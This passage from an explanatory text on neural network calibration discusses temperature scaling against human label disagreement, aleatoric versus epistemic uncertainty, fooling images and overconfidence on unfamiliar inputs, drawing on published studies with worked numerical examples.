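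On CIFAR-10H, Tao and colleagues used a 50-layer network with 97.3% accuracy. They fitted the temperature on half of the images and measured ECE on the other half. The network was overconfident even against voted labels, so fitting the temperature to those labels lowered its confidence, but not enough. The fitted temperature was 2.03, and it reduced the ECE against sampled human labels only from 4.97% to 4.29%. Fitting to the annotator distributions instead gave a temperature of 3.18 and an ECE of 1.51%. If the cat logit is 10 higher than the dog logit and the other categories are negligible, a temperature of 2.03 gives a confidence of 0.993, while 3.18 gives 0.96.

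Tao and colleagues prove two propositions that help explain these results. The first, about the direction of the error, applies to a group of ambiguous inputs when the voted label is always the majority category, a share q < 1 of the annotators choose that category, and the network gives it a probability above q. Under these conditions, a temperature fitted to voted labels will be lower than one fitted to the annotator distributions.

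The reason is easy to see for one image with a 70/30 split between cat and dog. Subtracting the log loss against the voted label from the log loss against the human split gives

difference = 0.3 × (cat logit − dog logit) ÷ T

If the network ranks cat first, this difference shrinks as T rises. At the temperature where the loss against the voted label is lowest, a small increase in T hardly changes that loss but still reduces the difference. The increase therefore reduces the loss against the human split, so that loss must be lowest at a higher temperature.

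The second proposition is that the average error on individual inputs does not shrink, and usually grows, as the annotators' entropy rises. The error is measured as the gap between the network's confidence and the share of annotators who agree with it. This holds if the network's confidence is about the same at every level of disagreement and the share of annotators who choose the most common label falls as entropy rises. For instance, if the confidence is always 0.99, the gap is 0.09 when 90% of annotators agree with the network and 0.29 when 70% do.

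The proof also holds only if confidence is higher than the majority share. If confidence were 0.95, the gap between them would be 0.05 for a unanimous image but only 0.02 for one with 97% agreement. Confidence also falls somewhat on images that people disagree about, as the weak correlations on CIFAR-10H show. This makes the gap grow more slowly, contrary to Tao and colleagues' argument that a link between confidence and disagreement would only make it grow faster. Still, in their tests on three combinations of data set and network, the average gap after temperature scaling rose steadily with entropy.

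### Corrections that use human disagreement

Tao and colleagues propose several corrections that don't change the network's weights. The simplest is to fit the temperature to the annotator distributions instead of the voted labels. They tested it on images and on ChaosNLI, a data set of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) describes ChaosNLI, a data set of sentence pairs selected because at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed on a label. Each pair then received 100 new labels. In one pair, the first sentence describes an elderly woman making a design on a loom, and the second states that she is sewing. The labels split 35, 31 and 34 across the three categories. The data set shows what happens when ambiguity is common, but it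 doesn't measure how common ambiguity is in ordinary text, because its pairs were chosen for borderline agreement.

The table gives the ECE against sampled human labels for the 50-layer image network and for RoBERTa-Large, a language model trained to classify sentence pairs:

| Correction | Labels used to fit it | CIFAR-10H | ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 4.97% | 27.79% |
| Temperature scaling | voted | 4.29% | 10.55% |
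| Matrix scaling with a penalty | voted | 4.46% | 11.55% |
| Temperature scaling | voted, then smoothed | 1.57% | 4.16% |
| Temperature scaling | one random annotator per input | 1.45% | 2.82% |
| Temperature scaling | annotator distribution | 1.51% | 3.22% |
| Matrix scaling with a penalty | annotator distribution | 1.25% | 2.57% |

In Tao and colleagues' experiments, the choice of labels mattered much more than the flexibility of the calibration method. Matrix scaling has many more parameters than temperature scaling, but it did slightly worse when both were fitted to voted labels and slightly better when both were fitted to annotator distributions. With voted labels, setting a different temperature for each input, based on features of its logits, was no better than using a single temperature.

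One label per input was enough to fit the temperature, provided it came from a randomly chosen annotator. The average log loss over random annotators is the same as the log loss against the annotator distribution, and with thousands of inputs the randomness mostly averages out. Memorization, the main obstacle to learning from single labels during training, isn't a problem here because a single temperature can't memorize the labels. Someone collecting data for calibration could therefore have each input labelled once, by a different random person, instead of paying several people to vote on each.

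The smoothed version needs no information about disagreement. It calculates the average probability that the network does not give to the voted label, takes that amount from each voted label, and spreads it evenly over all the categories. If the average is 0.05 and there are ten categories, the target becomes 0.955 for the voted category and 0.005 for each of the others.

Smoothing uses the network's own uncertainty to estimate how much people disagree, although voted labels contain no evidence of that disagreement. Across eight combinations of data set and network, it reduced ECE by between 9% and 77% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. The smallest improvement was for a network that classified skin lesions. Smoothing gave it a temperature of 3.98, but 2.68 would have best fit the annotator distributions.

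A further weakness of the skin lesion results is that Tao and colleagues simulated the annotators, because no public set of repeated diagnoses was available for those images. The simulated disagreement depended only on the image's agreed diagnosis, so a textbook melanoma and a doubtful one had the same chance of a dissenting label. CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI, which have real human labels, provide better evidence.

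### How large the effect is

The improvement on CIFAR-10H looks large when measured by ECE but small when measured by the Brier score. Tao and colleagues calculated Brier scores against the annotator distributions and got 0.112 when they fitted the temperature to voted labels and 0.110 when they fitted it to the distributions. A higher temperature reduces confidence on both clear and ambiguous images, so it can match average confidence to average human agreement without showing which images are ambiguous.

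*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, July 2026) reported a similar result. Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary single labels and another to the distributions of human labels, then compared their Brier scores on held-out data. The study tested three image networks, and three language models on two parts of ChaosNLI. In all nine configurations, the temperature fitted to the human distributions was higher than the one fitted to single labels and gave a better Brier score.

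| Data | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.002 to 0.003 |
| ChaosNLI, pairs from the SNLI collection | 0.045 to 0.053 |
| ChaosNLI, pairs from the MNLI collection | 0.074 to 0.134 |

The average was 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language. One would expect a higher average for language, since most CIFAR-10H images are fairly clear and ChaosNLI consists of borderline cases.

Dogah also asked whether the effect is greater in larger models. The effect increased with model size on the SNLI pairs, from 0.045 to 0.053, but decreased on the MNLI pairs. Dogah considers the MNLI result inconclusive because all three models were right only 50 to 53% of the time with three categories to choose from. The largest model's SNLI result is open to the same doubt, because that model was right only 53% of the time, compared with 75% for the smallest. On images, the effect differed between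 networks by at most about 0.001. These results don't establish that the effect depends on model size, and the largest model had only 340 million weights, far fewer than current leading models.

### Calibration without a single right answer

Baan and colleagues argue that measuring calibration against a majority label makes no sense when people genuinely disagree. They imagine an oracle that predicts the exact split of human labels for every input. Its top category always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%. But on an input with a 70/30 split its confidence is only 0.7, so it counts as underconfident under the standard definition. On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, the oracle has an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary RoBERTa model. It could lower its ECE only by predicting the human split less accurately.

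They propose measuring the error on each input instead. Their strictest measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the shares of annotators who chose each category. If the shares are 0.7 and 0.3 and the prediction is 0.9 and 0.1, the distance is 0.2. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The model made fewer very large errors, but it also matched the annotators almost exactly on fewer inputs.

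This measure requires many labels per input. With only one label, it becomes the absolute difference between the labelled category's probability and 1, which is not a proper score.

Tao and colleagues accept the criticism of majority labels but keep ECE. They reply that the problem disappears if ECE is measured against a randomly chosen annotator's label. When the oracle gives a confidence of 0.7, that annotator agrees with it 70% of the time, so the oracle is calibrated. This answers the oracle example and matches what a user experiences when comparing the network with one person's opinion.

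Even when the reference is a sampled human label, errors on clear and ambiguous images can cancel in the average, as with the daylight and night photographs, so we still need to look at single inputs. Tao and colleagues also report the Brier score and log loss, which penalize such errors.

### Whether human disagreement is the right standard

An annotator distribution gives the chance that a person would choose a label, which may differ from the chance that the label is true. A small photograph of a cat shows a cat even if 30% of people think it is a dog. Cheng and colleagues mention a collection of skin images in which laboratory tests confirmed the malignant cases, while the other labels came from agreement among doctors. If a test can determine the true label, a network should ideally predict the test result, and disagreement among doctors is only evidence about that result.

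In Singh and Pakrashi's study, the eight networks agreed with one another on 5,044 CIFAR-10H images where at least one person dissented. Judged by the data set's labels, most of the networks were wrong on only 8 of those images, so a confidence of 0.99 is not too high by that standard. It is too high as a prediction of what a person would say, but only on images where a substantial share of the annotators dissented.

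Singh and Pakrashi reply that such a defence works only when the right answer is known. When a network is in use, people rely on its uncertainty because they don't have the answer yet, and an image that divides careful observers may be worth checking again. This is a good reason to report disagreement alongside confidence, but it doesn't show that the two numbers should be equal when an outside fact can determine the right answer.

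For other tasks, there may be no such fact. Whether a face looks sad or neutral, or whether one sentence implies another in ordinary speech, depends at least partly on how people understand the face or the sentences. Human judgments are then much closer to what the network should predict, but someone still has to decide whose judgments count. Dogah notes that the annotators of both CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI were English-speaking. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that one population's uncertainty is not universally correct, and that careless annotators can be hard to distinguish from sincere dissenters. They also point out that one set of votes may combine groups with different views. A 50/50 split could come from 100 people who were all unsure, or from two groups of 50 who were each certain of a different answer.

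## Unfamiliar inputs: when no category fits

Suppose a classifier has only two categories, cat and dog. A blurred photograph of an animal that could be either is ambiguous, because both categories fit. A sharp photograph of a teapot is unfamiliar, because it is unlike the training data, and neither category fits. But an unfamiliar input can still fit a category. For example, a charcoal drawing of a cat is unfamiliar if the network was trained only on photographs.

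The network can give the same probabilities for the blurred animal and the teapot, so the probabilities alone don't show which picture produced them. If the cat and dog logits are equal, the output is 50/50. The blurred animal could get that output because it shows signs of both, and the teapot could get it because hardly anything in the picture affects either logit. If the cat logit is 4.6 higher than the dog logit, the output is 99/1. The blurred animal could get that output because training labels chosen by vote hid people's disagreement, and the teapot could get it because its handle resembles a cat's tail.

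A sharper photograph might show whether the blurred animal is a cat or a dog, and until then a 50/50 split is a fair prediction. No split between cat and dog describes the teapot, so the user should reject that picture or add a category.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers call uncertainty that comes from ambiguity or noise in the data aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data epistemic. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) distinguish the two by whether more training data reduces them. Adding labelled charcoal drawings to the training set reduces the epistemic uncertainty about the next drawing. Adding more blurred pictures of animals, each labelled by a different person, does not reduce the aleatoric uncertainty, because people still disagree about what the pictures show.

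Mukhoti and colleagues add that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only for the kinds of input that the data contain. The probability of "cat" for a given picture is the share of such pictures labeled "cat". If the data contain no such pictures, this share is zero divided by zero.

One way to separate the two types is to train several networks from different random starting weights and average their probabilities. The entropy of the average then has two parts:

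entropy of the average = average entropy of the individual networks + disagreement between the networks

The technical name for the disagreement term is mutual information. With two networks, the blurred animal and the teapot might give these results:

| Picture | Network 1 (cat, dog) | Network 2 (cat, dog) | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred animal | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
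| Teapot | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

(The last row is off by 0.01 because of rounding.) The average is 50/50 for both pictures, so only the disagreement tells them apart.

Mukhoti and colleagues use the same equation to prove that a single network can be misleading. If the networks' averaged predictions for two inputs have the same entropy, the individual predictions must have lower entropy on average for the input that causes more disagreement. At least one network therefore gives a more confident prediction for the teapot than for the blurred animal. Someone who trains only one network cannot tell whether it is one that does this.

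### Ambiguous digits and pictures of clothes

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has too few ambiguous pictures to test this, so Mukhoti and colleagues made some. They used a network that compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into a picture. By mixing the lists for two digits, they produced pictures that resemble both. They sampled the labels from other networks' softmax probabilities, so the labels only imitate human disagreement.

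The researchers trained three networks on 60,000 ordinary and 60,000 ambiguous digits, then tested whether the entropy of the softmax output could separate digits from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. A randomly chosen picture of clothes had higher entropy than a randomly chosen digit 83 to 84% of the time, where chance would give 50%. This score overstates how well entropy separates clothes from ambiguous digits, because half of the digits were ordinary ones with low entropy. If entropy separated the ordinary digits from the clothes perfectly, a score of 84% would mean that clothes had higher entropy than ambiguous digits only 68% of the time.

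Yet all three networks had an ECE of only 2.1 to 2.3% on the digits. A network can therefore be well calibrated on familiar data, including ambiguous data, and still give the same output for a shirt as for a digit that is half 4 and half 9.

Confusing the two types of uncertainty can also waste labelling effort. In another experiment, the researchers started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly chose five more to label, from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every ordinary one. Accuracy never rose above about 50% when they chose the digits with the highest softmax entropy, but it reached 70% with 240 labels when they chose the digits least like those already labelled, judged by the values in the network's last layers.

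### Limits of the two-way split

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than their definitions imply. More labels won't settle what a blurred photograph shows, but a better camera might. The uncertainty is irreducible only if the system has to use small, blurred photographs, which is its designer's choice. An input can also have both types of uncertainty, such as a smudged charcoal drawing given to a model trained only on photographs.

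The teapot fits the definition of epistemic uncertainty poorly because the network lacks a suitable category as much as it lacks data. Another million photographs of cats and dogs would not help, and photographs of teapots would help only if someone also changed the list of categories.

Epistemic uncertainty is also difficult to measure. Disagreement between networks can reveal a lack of data, but only if the networks behave differently where data are missing. Mukhoti and colleagues trained three networks to separate points in two interlocking crescents. The averaged output was uncertain only along the boundary between the crescents and confident everywhere else, including areas with no training points. They attribute this to the task being so simple that all the networks generalise in the same way.

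### Why a fixed list does not explain high confidence

A common explanation for a network's confident answer about a teapot, when teapots aren't among its categories, is that the network has to choose a category from its list. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024), for example, attributes the weakness of softmax scores on unknown categories to training on a closed set of classes. In the simplest version of the argument, the listed categories have to share all the probability, so one of them must get a high share even for a teapot.

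The fixed list of categories explains why the network's answer is wrong, but not why its confidence is high, because the network could assign equal probability to every category.

An experiment confirms that a network with a fixed list of categories can have low confidence on inputs that fit none of them. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a network normally on CIFAR-10 and measured an average confidence of 0.825 on blurred random noise. They then trained another network with the same ten categories, but added noise images to the training data, with equal probabilities for all categories as the target. This network's average confidence on such noise was 0.100, the lowest possible with ten categories, and its error rate on CIFAR-10 was the same as the first network's, at 8.87%.

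A better explanation is about training, not the list. The log loss covers only the training pictures, so it doesn't penalise a confident answer about a teapot. This explains why training allows high confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but training allows low confidence on them too. To see why the confidence is high, we need to look at which parts of a picture affect the logits.

### Learned features in strange pictures

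A network trained to separate cats from dogs benefits only from features that differ between them. Both animals have fur, eyes and four legs, so these contribute little to the gap between the logits, while pointed ears contribute more. Suppose one unit responds to pointed shapes, with weights of 2 for cat and −2 for dog. If the spout of a teapot gives this unit a value of 1.5, the cat logit rises to 3 and the dog logit falls to −3. With no other contributions, the confidence in cat is 0.998. The teapot's lack of fur, eyes and legs doesn't lower this confidence, because those features don't help separate cats from dogs.

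In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed how overconfident networks can be on unfamiliar inputs. They used two older networks, LeNet and AlexNet. LeNet classified MNIST digits with an error rate of 0.94%, and AlexNet classified ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories with an error rate of 42.6%.

The researchers imitated evolution to find pictures that the network would classify with high confidence. For each category, a program stored the picture that had received the highest confidence so far. At each step, it took one of the stored pictures, changed it at random, and checked whether the result received higher confidence than the stored picture for any category. In one version, every pixel could change separately, which produced pictures like television static. In the other, a formula calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which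 produced patterns with symmetry and repetition.

| Network | Type of picture | Generations of search | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | static | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | static | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

People could not recognise the digits in any of the LeNet pictures shown. Static was much less effective on AlexNet, although the network's confidence still reached at least 99% in 45 of the 1,000 categories. AlexNet's median confidence on patterns was similar to its confidence on real photographs.

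Many of the patterns contained some feature of the category the network chose. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. When the researchers removed some copies of a repeated element, confidence often fell slightly, so the copies had been adding to the logit. A real baseball doesn't have dozens of seams, so the network had apparently learned about the stitching but much less about the shape of the whole object.

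Different networks shared some of these features. The researchers trained two networks of the same design on ImageNet from different random starting weights, and made patterns for each. On average, the other network chose the same category for 64% of them, compared with about 0.1% by chance. But both networks had confidence above 99% for only 6% of the patterns, so the extreme confidence usually depended on details specific to one network.

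The experiment shows that such pictures exist, but not how often they occur, because the search selected pictures for high confidence. An unaltered picture of a teapot will usually match the learned features less well than these pictures do. Still, a minimum confidence threshold can't exclude pictures like these. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reports that a threshold on the softmax probability helped somewhat with unknown categories but did not solve the problem of fooling images.

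Nguyen and colleagues also suggest a more general explanation. A classifier divides the space of possible pictures among its categories, and the region for "starfish" can be far larger than the part that starfish photographs occupy. The classifier can assign high confidence to a picture deep inside that region, even if it isn't close to any starfish photograph.

### Confidence far from the training data

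Hein and colleagues proved a version of this idea for ReLU networks, whose units replace negative totals with zero. Their theorem concerns what happens when someone takes almost any input and multiplies all its values by a larger and larger number. The proof has four steps:

1. As long as no unit switches between zero and a positive value, each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The space of inputs therefore consists of regions, and within each region every logit changes in a straight line.
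2. A network has a finite number of units, so it has a finite number of regions. The regions are convex, which means that a straight path can't leave one and come back to it. From some point on, the path stays in a single region.
3. In that region, each logit rises or falls at a constant rate along the path. The logit with the highest rate eventually overtakes the others, and its lead over them grows without limit.
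4. Softmax turns an unlimited lead into a confidence that approaches 1.

The simplest case has one input value, x, and two categories. If the cat logit is 2x and the dog logit is 0, the margin for cat is 2x, and the confidence in cat is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2x)):

| x | Margin | Confidence in cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.99995 |

Suppose all the cats in the training data have x between 0.5 and 1.5. An input at 5 is unlike any of them, but the network is more confident about it than about any real cat. The margin measures how far the input is from the boundary at zero, regardless of how far it is from the data.

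A larger network can bend the line, but it can bend it only a finite number of times. Two more units could change the margin to

2x + 3 × max(0, x − 1) − 4 × max(0, x − 2)

The slope is then 2 up to x = 1, 5 between 1 and 2, and 1 after that. The margin is 7 at x = 2 and 15 at x = 10, and it keeps rising. Unless the final slope is exactly zero, the margin grows or falls forever.

Temperature scaling doesn't remove the effect either. In the original example, a temperature of 2 halves the margin from 2x to x, so the confidence reaches 0.99995 at x = 10 instead of x = 5.

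The theorem covers most common building blocks of image networks, including convolutional layers and pooling. It requires the last layer to be a weighted sum and the rates in the final region to differ between categories. The second condition would fail in a region where every unit in the last hidden layer is zero, because all the logits would then be constant. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak for normally trained networks. The phrase "almost any input" excludes the rare directions in which two logits tie for the highest rate.

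The theorem doesn't apply to some network designs. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer for each input, keeps the logits within fixed limits. The confidence therefore can't get arbitrarily close to 1, but it can still be very high. With two categories, a margin of 15 gives a confidence of 0.9999997.

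Radial basis function networks also avoid this overconfidence. Each unit's response fades quickly as the input gets farther from a stored training example. Suppose a stored cat adds 10 × exp(−d²) to the cat logit at distance d, and the dog logit is zero. The confidence in cat is 0.975 at a distance of 1 but only 0.5003 at a distance of 3. Hein and colleagues prove that, far from the data, such networks give all the categories nearly equal probabilities. This is further evidence against the fixed-list explanation, since these networks also apply softmax to a fixed list.

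### Pictures have limited pixel values

The theorem describes inputs scaled up without limit, but pixel values are bounded. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, multiplying a pixel of 0.5 by anything above 2 takes it out of range. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a network will be confident about a photograph of a teapot.

Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise by increasing factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the resulting inputs had values outside the permitted range, so they were no longer valid pictures. After the researchers moved the values back into that range, confidence was still above 95% for 98.7% of the MNIST network's inputs and 99.9% of the CIFAR-10 network's. The method can therefore find valid pictures that the network classifies with high confidence,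 although the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

They also measured average confidence on pictures from other collections, without any scaling:

| Training data | Pictures tested | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | new MNIST digits | 0.991 |
| MNIST digits | handwritten letters | 0.821 |
| MNIST digits | clothes | 0.654 |
| MNIST digits | grey CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.492 |
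| MNIST digits | blurred noise | 0.463 |
| CIFAR-10 | new CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.949 |
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 0.800 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of classrooms | 0.738 |
| CIFAR-10 | blurred noise | 0.825 |

Confidence is lower on every unfamiliar collection than on the familiar one, but still far above the 0.1 that equal probabilities would give. When the researchers slightly adjusted noise images to raise the confidence, the average rose to 1.000 for both networks.

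### Training on noise and adding a category

Hein and colleagues propose changing the training. In the simpler of their two methods, half of each training batch consists of noise pictures, and the loss rewards equal probabilities on them. The second method first searches the neighbourhood of each noise picture for the version with the highest confidence, then trains the network on that version. For CIFAR-10, the average confidences were:

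| Pictures tested | Ordinary training | Noise | Worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Blurred noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Training on ordinary noise barely reduced overconfidence on adjusted noise, so the second method is needed. Neither method helped with CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10 but belong to different categories. Training a network to give noise low confidence apparently does little to lower its confidence on unfamiliar photographs. Even with the second method, scaling an input up far enough still produced high confidence, as the theorem implies.

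Another approach is to add a category for everything else. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 of their fooling images to the ImageNet training data as category 1,001, retrained the network and repeated the search. The network's median confidence on the new patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The same approach failed with the digits. After 15 rounds of adding fooling images and retraining, the search still found unrecognisable pictures that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

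The success with ImageNet may also be more limited than it looks. The researchers tested the retrained network on 70 patterns that people had bred on a website because they resembled real objects, and it put 45 of them in the new category. The network had learned to recognise the style of the patterns, which is different from recognising that a picture shows none of the listed objects.

An ordinary extra category is not guaranteed to get the highest logit far from the training data, because its logit also follows a straight line and another category's logit may rise faster. Rashid and colleagues therefore calculate the extra logit from the squares of the values in the last hidden layer, with positive weights, so that it eventually exceeds any logit that follows a straight line. For example, if the cat logit is 2x, the dog logit is 0 and the extra logit is 0.1x², the confidence in cat is 0.999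 at x = 5, 0.5 at x = 20 and close to zero at x = 25.

The example also shows that the guarantee does not specify how far away an input must be before the extra category takes over. On noise multiplied by 10,000, the squared version rejected every input, while the ordinary extra category's results varied widely between training runs. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the two did about equally well on more realistic unfamiliar pictures. Both had trained on 300,000 varied pictures as examples of "none of these", which probably explains most of their success on realistic inputs.

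### Drift towards the best constant guess

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that as inputs become less familiar, a network's predictions often move towards the same fixed answer. This answer is close to the best constant guess, which is the single prediction that would give the lowest average loss if made for every input. The finding challenges the view that networks are generally overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

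With log loss, the best constant guess gives each category a probability equal to its share of the training labels. If ten categories are equally common, each gets 0.1, so moving towards this guess lowers a network's confidence. But if 95% of the training pictures are cats, the guess gives cat a probability of 0.95, so a network that behaved exactly as Kang and colleagues describe could still be 95% confident that a teapot is a cat.

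The researchers trained networks on eight data sets and tested each on stranger data:

| Training data | Stranger data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | the same categories with artificial damage, such as noise |
| ImageNet photographs | sketches, and renditions in other styles |
| Product photographs of office and household objects | ordinary photographs, clip art and art |
| Living things | different subtypes of the same categories |
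| Non-living things | different subtypes of the same categories |
| Amazon reviews | reviews by other users |
| Skin images | images of patients from other countries |
| Photographs of faces, labelled by age | blurred versions |

Researchers measured how much a test set differed from the training data by training a simple classifier to tell the two apart. A score of 0.5 meant that the classifier did no better than chance, and a score of 1 meant that it separated them perfectly. In general, the higher the score, the closer the network's predictions were to the best constant guess. This pattern held for images and text, for several network designs and for three loss functions.

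None of these tests is quite like the teapot. A sketch of a goldfish still belongs to the goldfish category, and most of the other test sets also contain new versions of familiar categories. The result for reviews is weaker evidence than the others, because the researchers made the test set stranger by keeping only reviews that the network had misclassified. Wrong answers tend to have lower confidence anyway, so this selection alone could produce part of the drift.

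The proposed explanation has two parts. First, strange inputs lead to smaller values in the later layers. A layer's weights respond strongly to the combinations of values that were useful in training and hardly at all to others. Strange inputs tend to produce these other combinations, so the signal shrinks with each layer. Second, the biases do not depend on the input, so they determine the output when the signal fades. In trained networks, the output they produce is close to the best constant guess.

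Kang and colleagues found both parts when they tested networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with rotated digits and noisy photographs. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same trends. The outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero, because some of their networks predicted a number together with its uncertainty, and the predicted uncertainty rose as the inputs became stranger.

The paper reports two exceptions. When the researchers deliberately altered MNIST digits to cause errors, the predictions moved away from the constant guess and the values inside the network grew. The other exception was the network that estimated age from faces. Blurring moved its predictions towards the constant guess, but adding scattered bright and dark pixels moved them away and raised the estimated age. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.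 If so, the speckles had the same effect as the red stitching in the "baseball" pattern, since each gave a strange input a feature that the network used.

Drift towards the best constant guess can be useful if that guess is a cautious action. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each option: 1 for naming the right category, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common categories, always naming the same one earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4, or −3.5, while declining always earns 0. As predictions drift towards these averages, declining becomes the option with the highest predicted reward. On four data sets, the network declined more often as the inputs became less familiar. An ordinary classifier didn't, because declining was never the correct label in its training.

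### Missing familiar features

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) offers a related explanation of why logits can help detect unfamiliar objects. It proposes that the logits are low because the features the network learned in training are missing, not because the network detects anything new in the picture. A network trained on cats and dogs would then give a teapot low logits because it lacks ears and a snout, and its spout would have no effect.

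*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports two experiments that fit the hypothesis. For a network trained on MNIST digits, handwritten characters from other alphabets, which contain strokes like those in digits, were harder to detect as unfamiliar than noise was. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, unfamiliar photographs were harder to detect when the researchers shrank them whole than when they cropped them. Cropping breaks up a photograph's overall structure. But noise both lacks familiar features and contains new ones, so these experiments can't show which difference matters.

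If the hypothesis is right, detection should fail when an input contains familiar features alongside something new. For example, a network trained on cats but not teapots should fail to flag a photograph of a cat next to a teapot. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) describes a similar failure in anomaly detection, the search for unusual inputs. Methods that rely only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose new features the network does not represent well. The paper reports that treating the unexplained parts of an input as a sign of an anomaly reduced these misses.

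*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a network may detect new features and then discard them through small weights. Suppose a cat-dog network has a unit that responds to spouts, with a weight of 0.01 for both categories. A teapot could give the unit a value of 5, but this would add only 0.05 to each logit and would not change the gap between them. The small weights help with cats and dogs by removing irrelevant information, but that information could have shown that the picture was of something else.

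Their method combines the values before and after multiplication by the weights. Removing either set made it worse at detecting unknown categories. This is evidence that the last layer loses useful information, so the familiarity hypothesis may describe the logits better than it describes the whole network.

### How far the results fit together

Hein and colleagues prove that confidence rises away from the training data, while Kang and colleagues find that it usually falls. These results are compatible because the two groups mean different things by "away". Hein and colleagues keep the input's pattern fixed and increase its size without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues change the pattern and keep the values within a normal range. In the theoretical part of their paper, Kang and colleagues even assume that no input exceeds a fixed size.

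The four-pixel network from the beginning can show both effects. Its two hidden units had the weights 1, −1, 1, 1 and −1, 1, 2, 2, and all its biases were zero:

| Pixels | Hidden units | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0.5, 0.5 (original) | 2, 1 | 3, 1, −1 | 0.87 |
| 10, 0, 5, 5 (original times ten) | 20, 10 | 30, 10, −10 | over 0.99999999 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 |
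| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 6, 0, 0 | 0.995 |

All four rows use the same weights. The second row follows the theorem, but its pixel values are not valid. In the third row, the pattern matches neither unit's weights, so the signal disappears and only the biases remain. Because these are zero, the probabilities are equal, as Kang and colleagues would predict for equally common categories. The fourth row comes from searching all valid pictures for the highest confidence, as Nguyen and colleagues did with far larger networks.

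Confidence therefore depends on how strongly an input activates the features that separate the categories, and only indirectly on how strange the input is. Strange inputs usually activate these features less, which explains the lower average confidence that Hein and colleagues measured. This also fits the MNIST network's results, where confidence was highest for letters and lowest for noise. But the CIFAR-10 network was more confident about blurred noise than about unfamiliar photographs, although noise is surely stranger to a person. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say when the drift will occur or how strong it will be.

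The drift also does little to prevent overconfidence when an unfamiliar input closely resembles a listed category. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for new categories so similar to the training categories that networks confidently mistake one for the other. A photograph of a wolf has nearly every feature that separates dogs from cats, so a cat-dog network is likely to be more confident about the wolf than about the teapot.

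## How adjusting the weights changes accuracy and confidence

Training raises accuracy by making the correct class's logit the largest for more pictures, and it raises confidence by widening the gaps between logits. Both changes lower the log loss on the training pictures. Early in training, the loss falls mainly because the network classifies more pictures correctly. Later, when it already classifies nearly every training picture correctly, the loss falls mainly because the gaps keep widening, which can make the probabilities less reliable on new pictures.

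### The stages of a training run

The table follows one training picture, labelled cat, through an imaginary run of the cat-dog-truck network:

| Stage | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Category | Confidence | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 0.1, 0.2, 0 | dog | 0.37 | 1.10 |
| Order corrected | 0.5, 0.2, −0.3 | cat | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Margin of 2 | 3, 1, −1 | cat | 0.87 | 0.14 |
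| Margin of 4 | 6, 2, −2 | cat | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Accuracy improves only between the first and second rows. After that, the margin is positive and the answer stays the same, but the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

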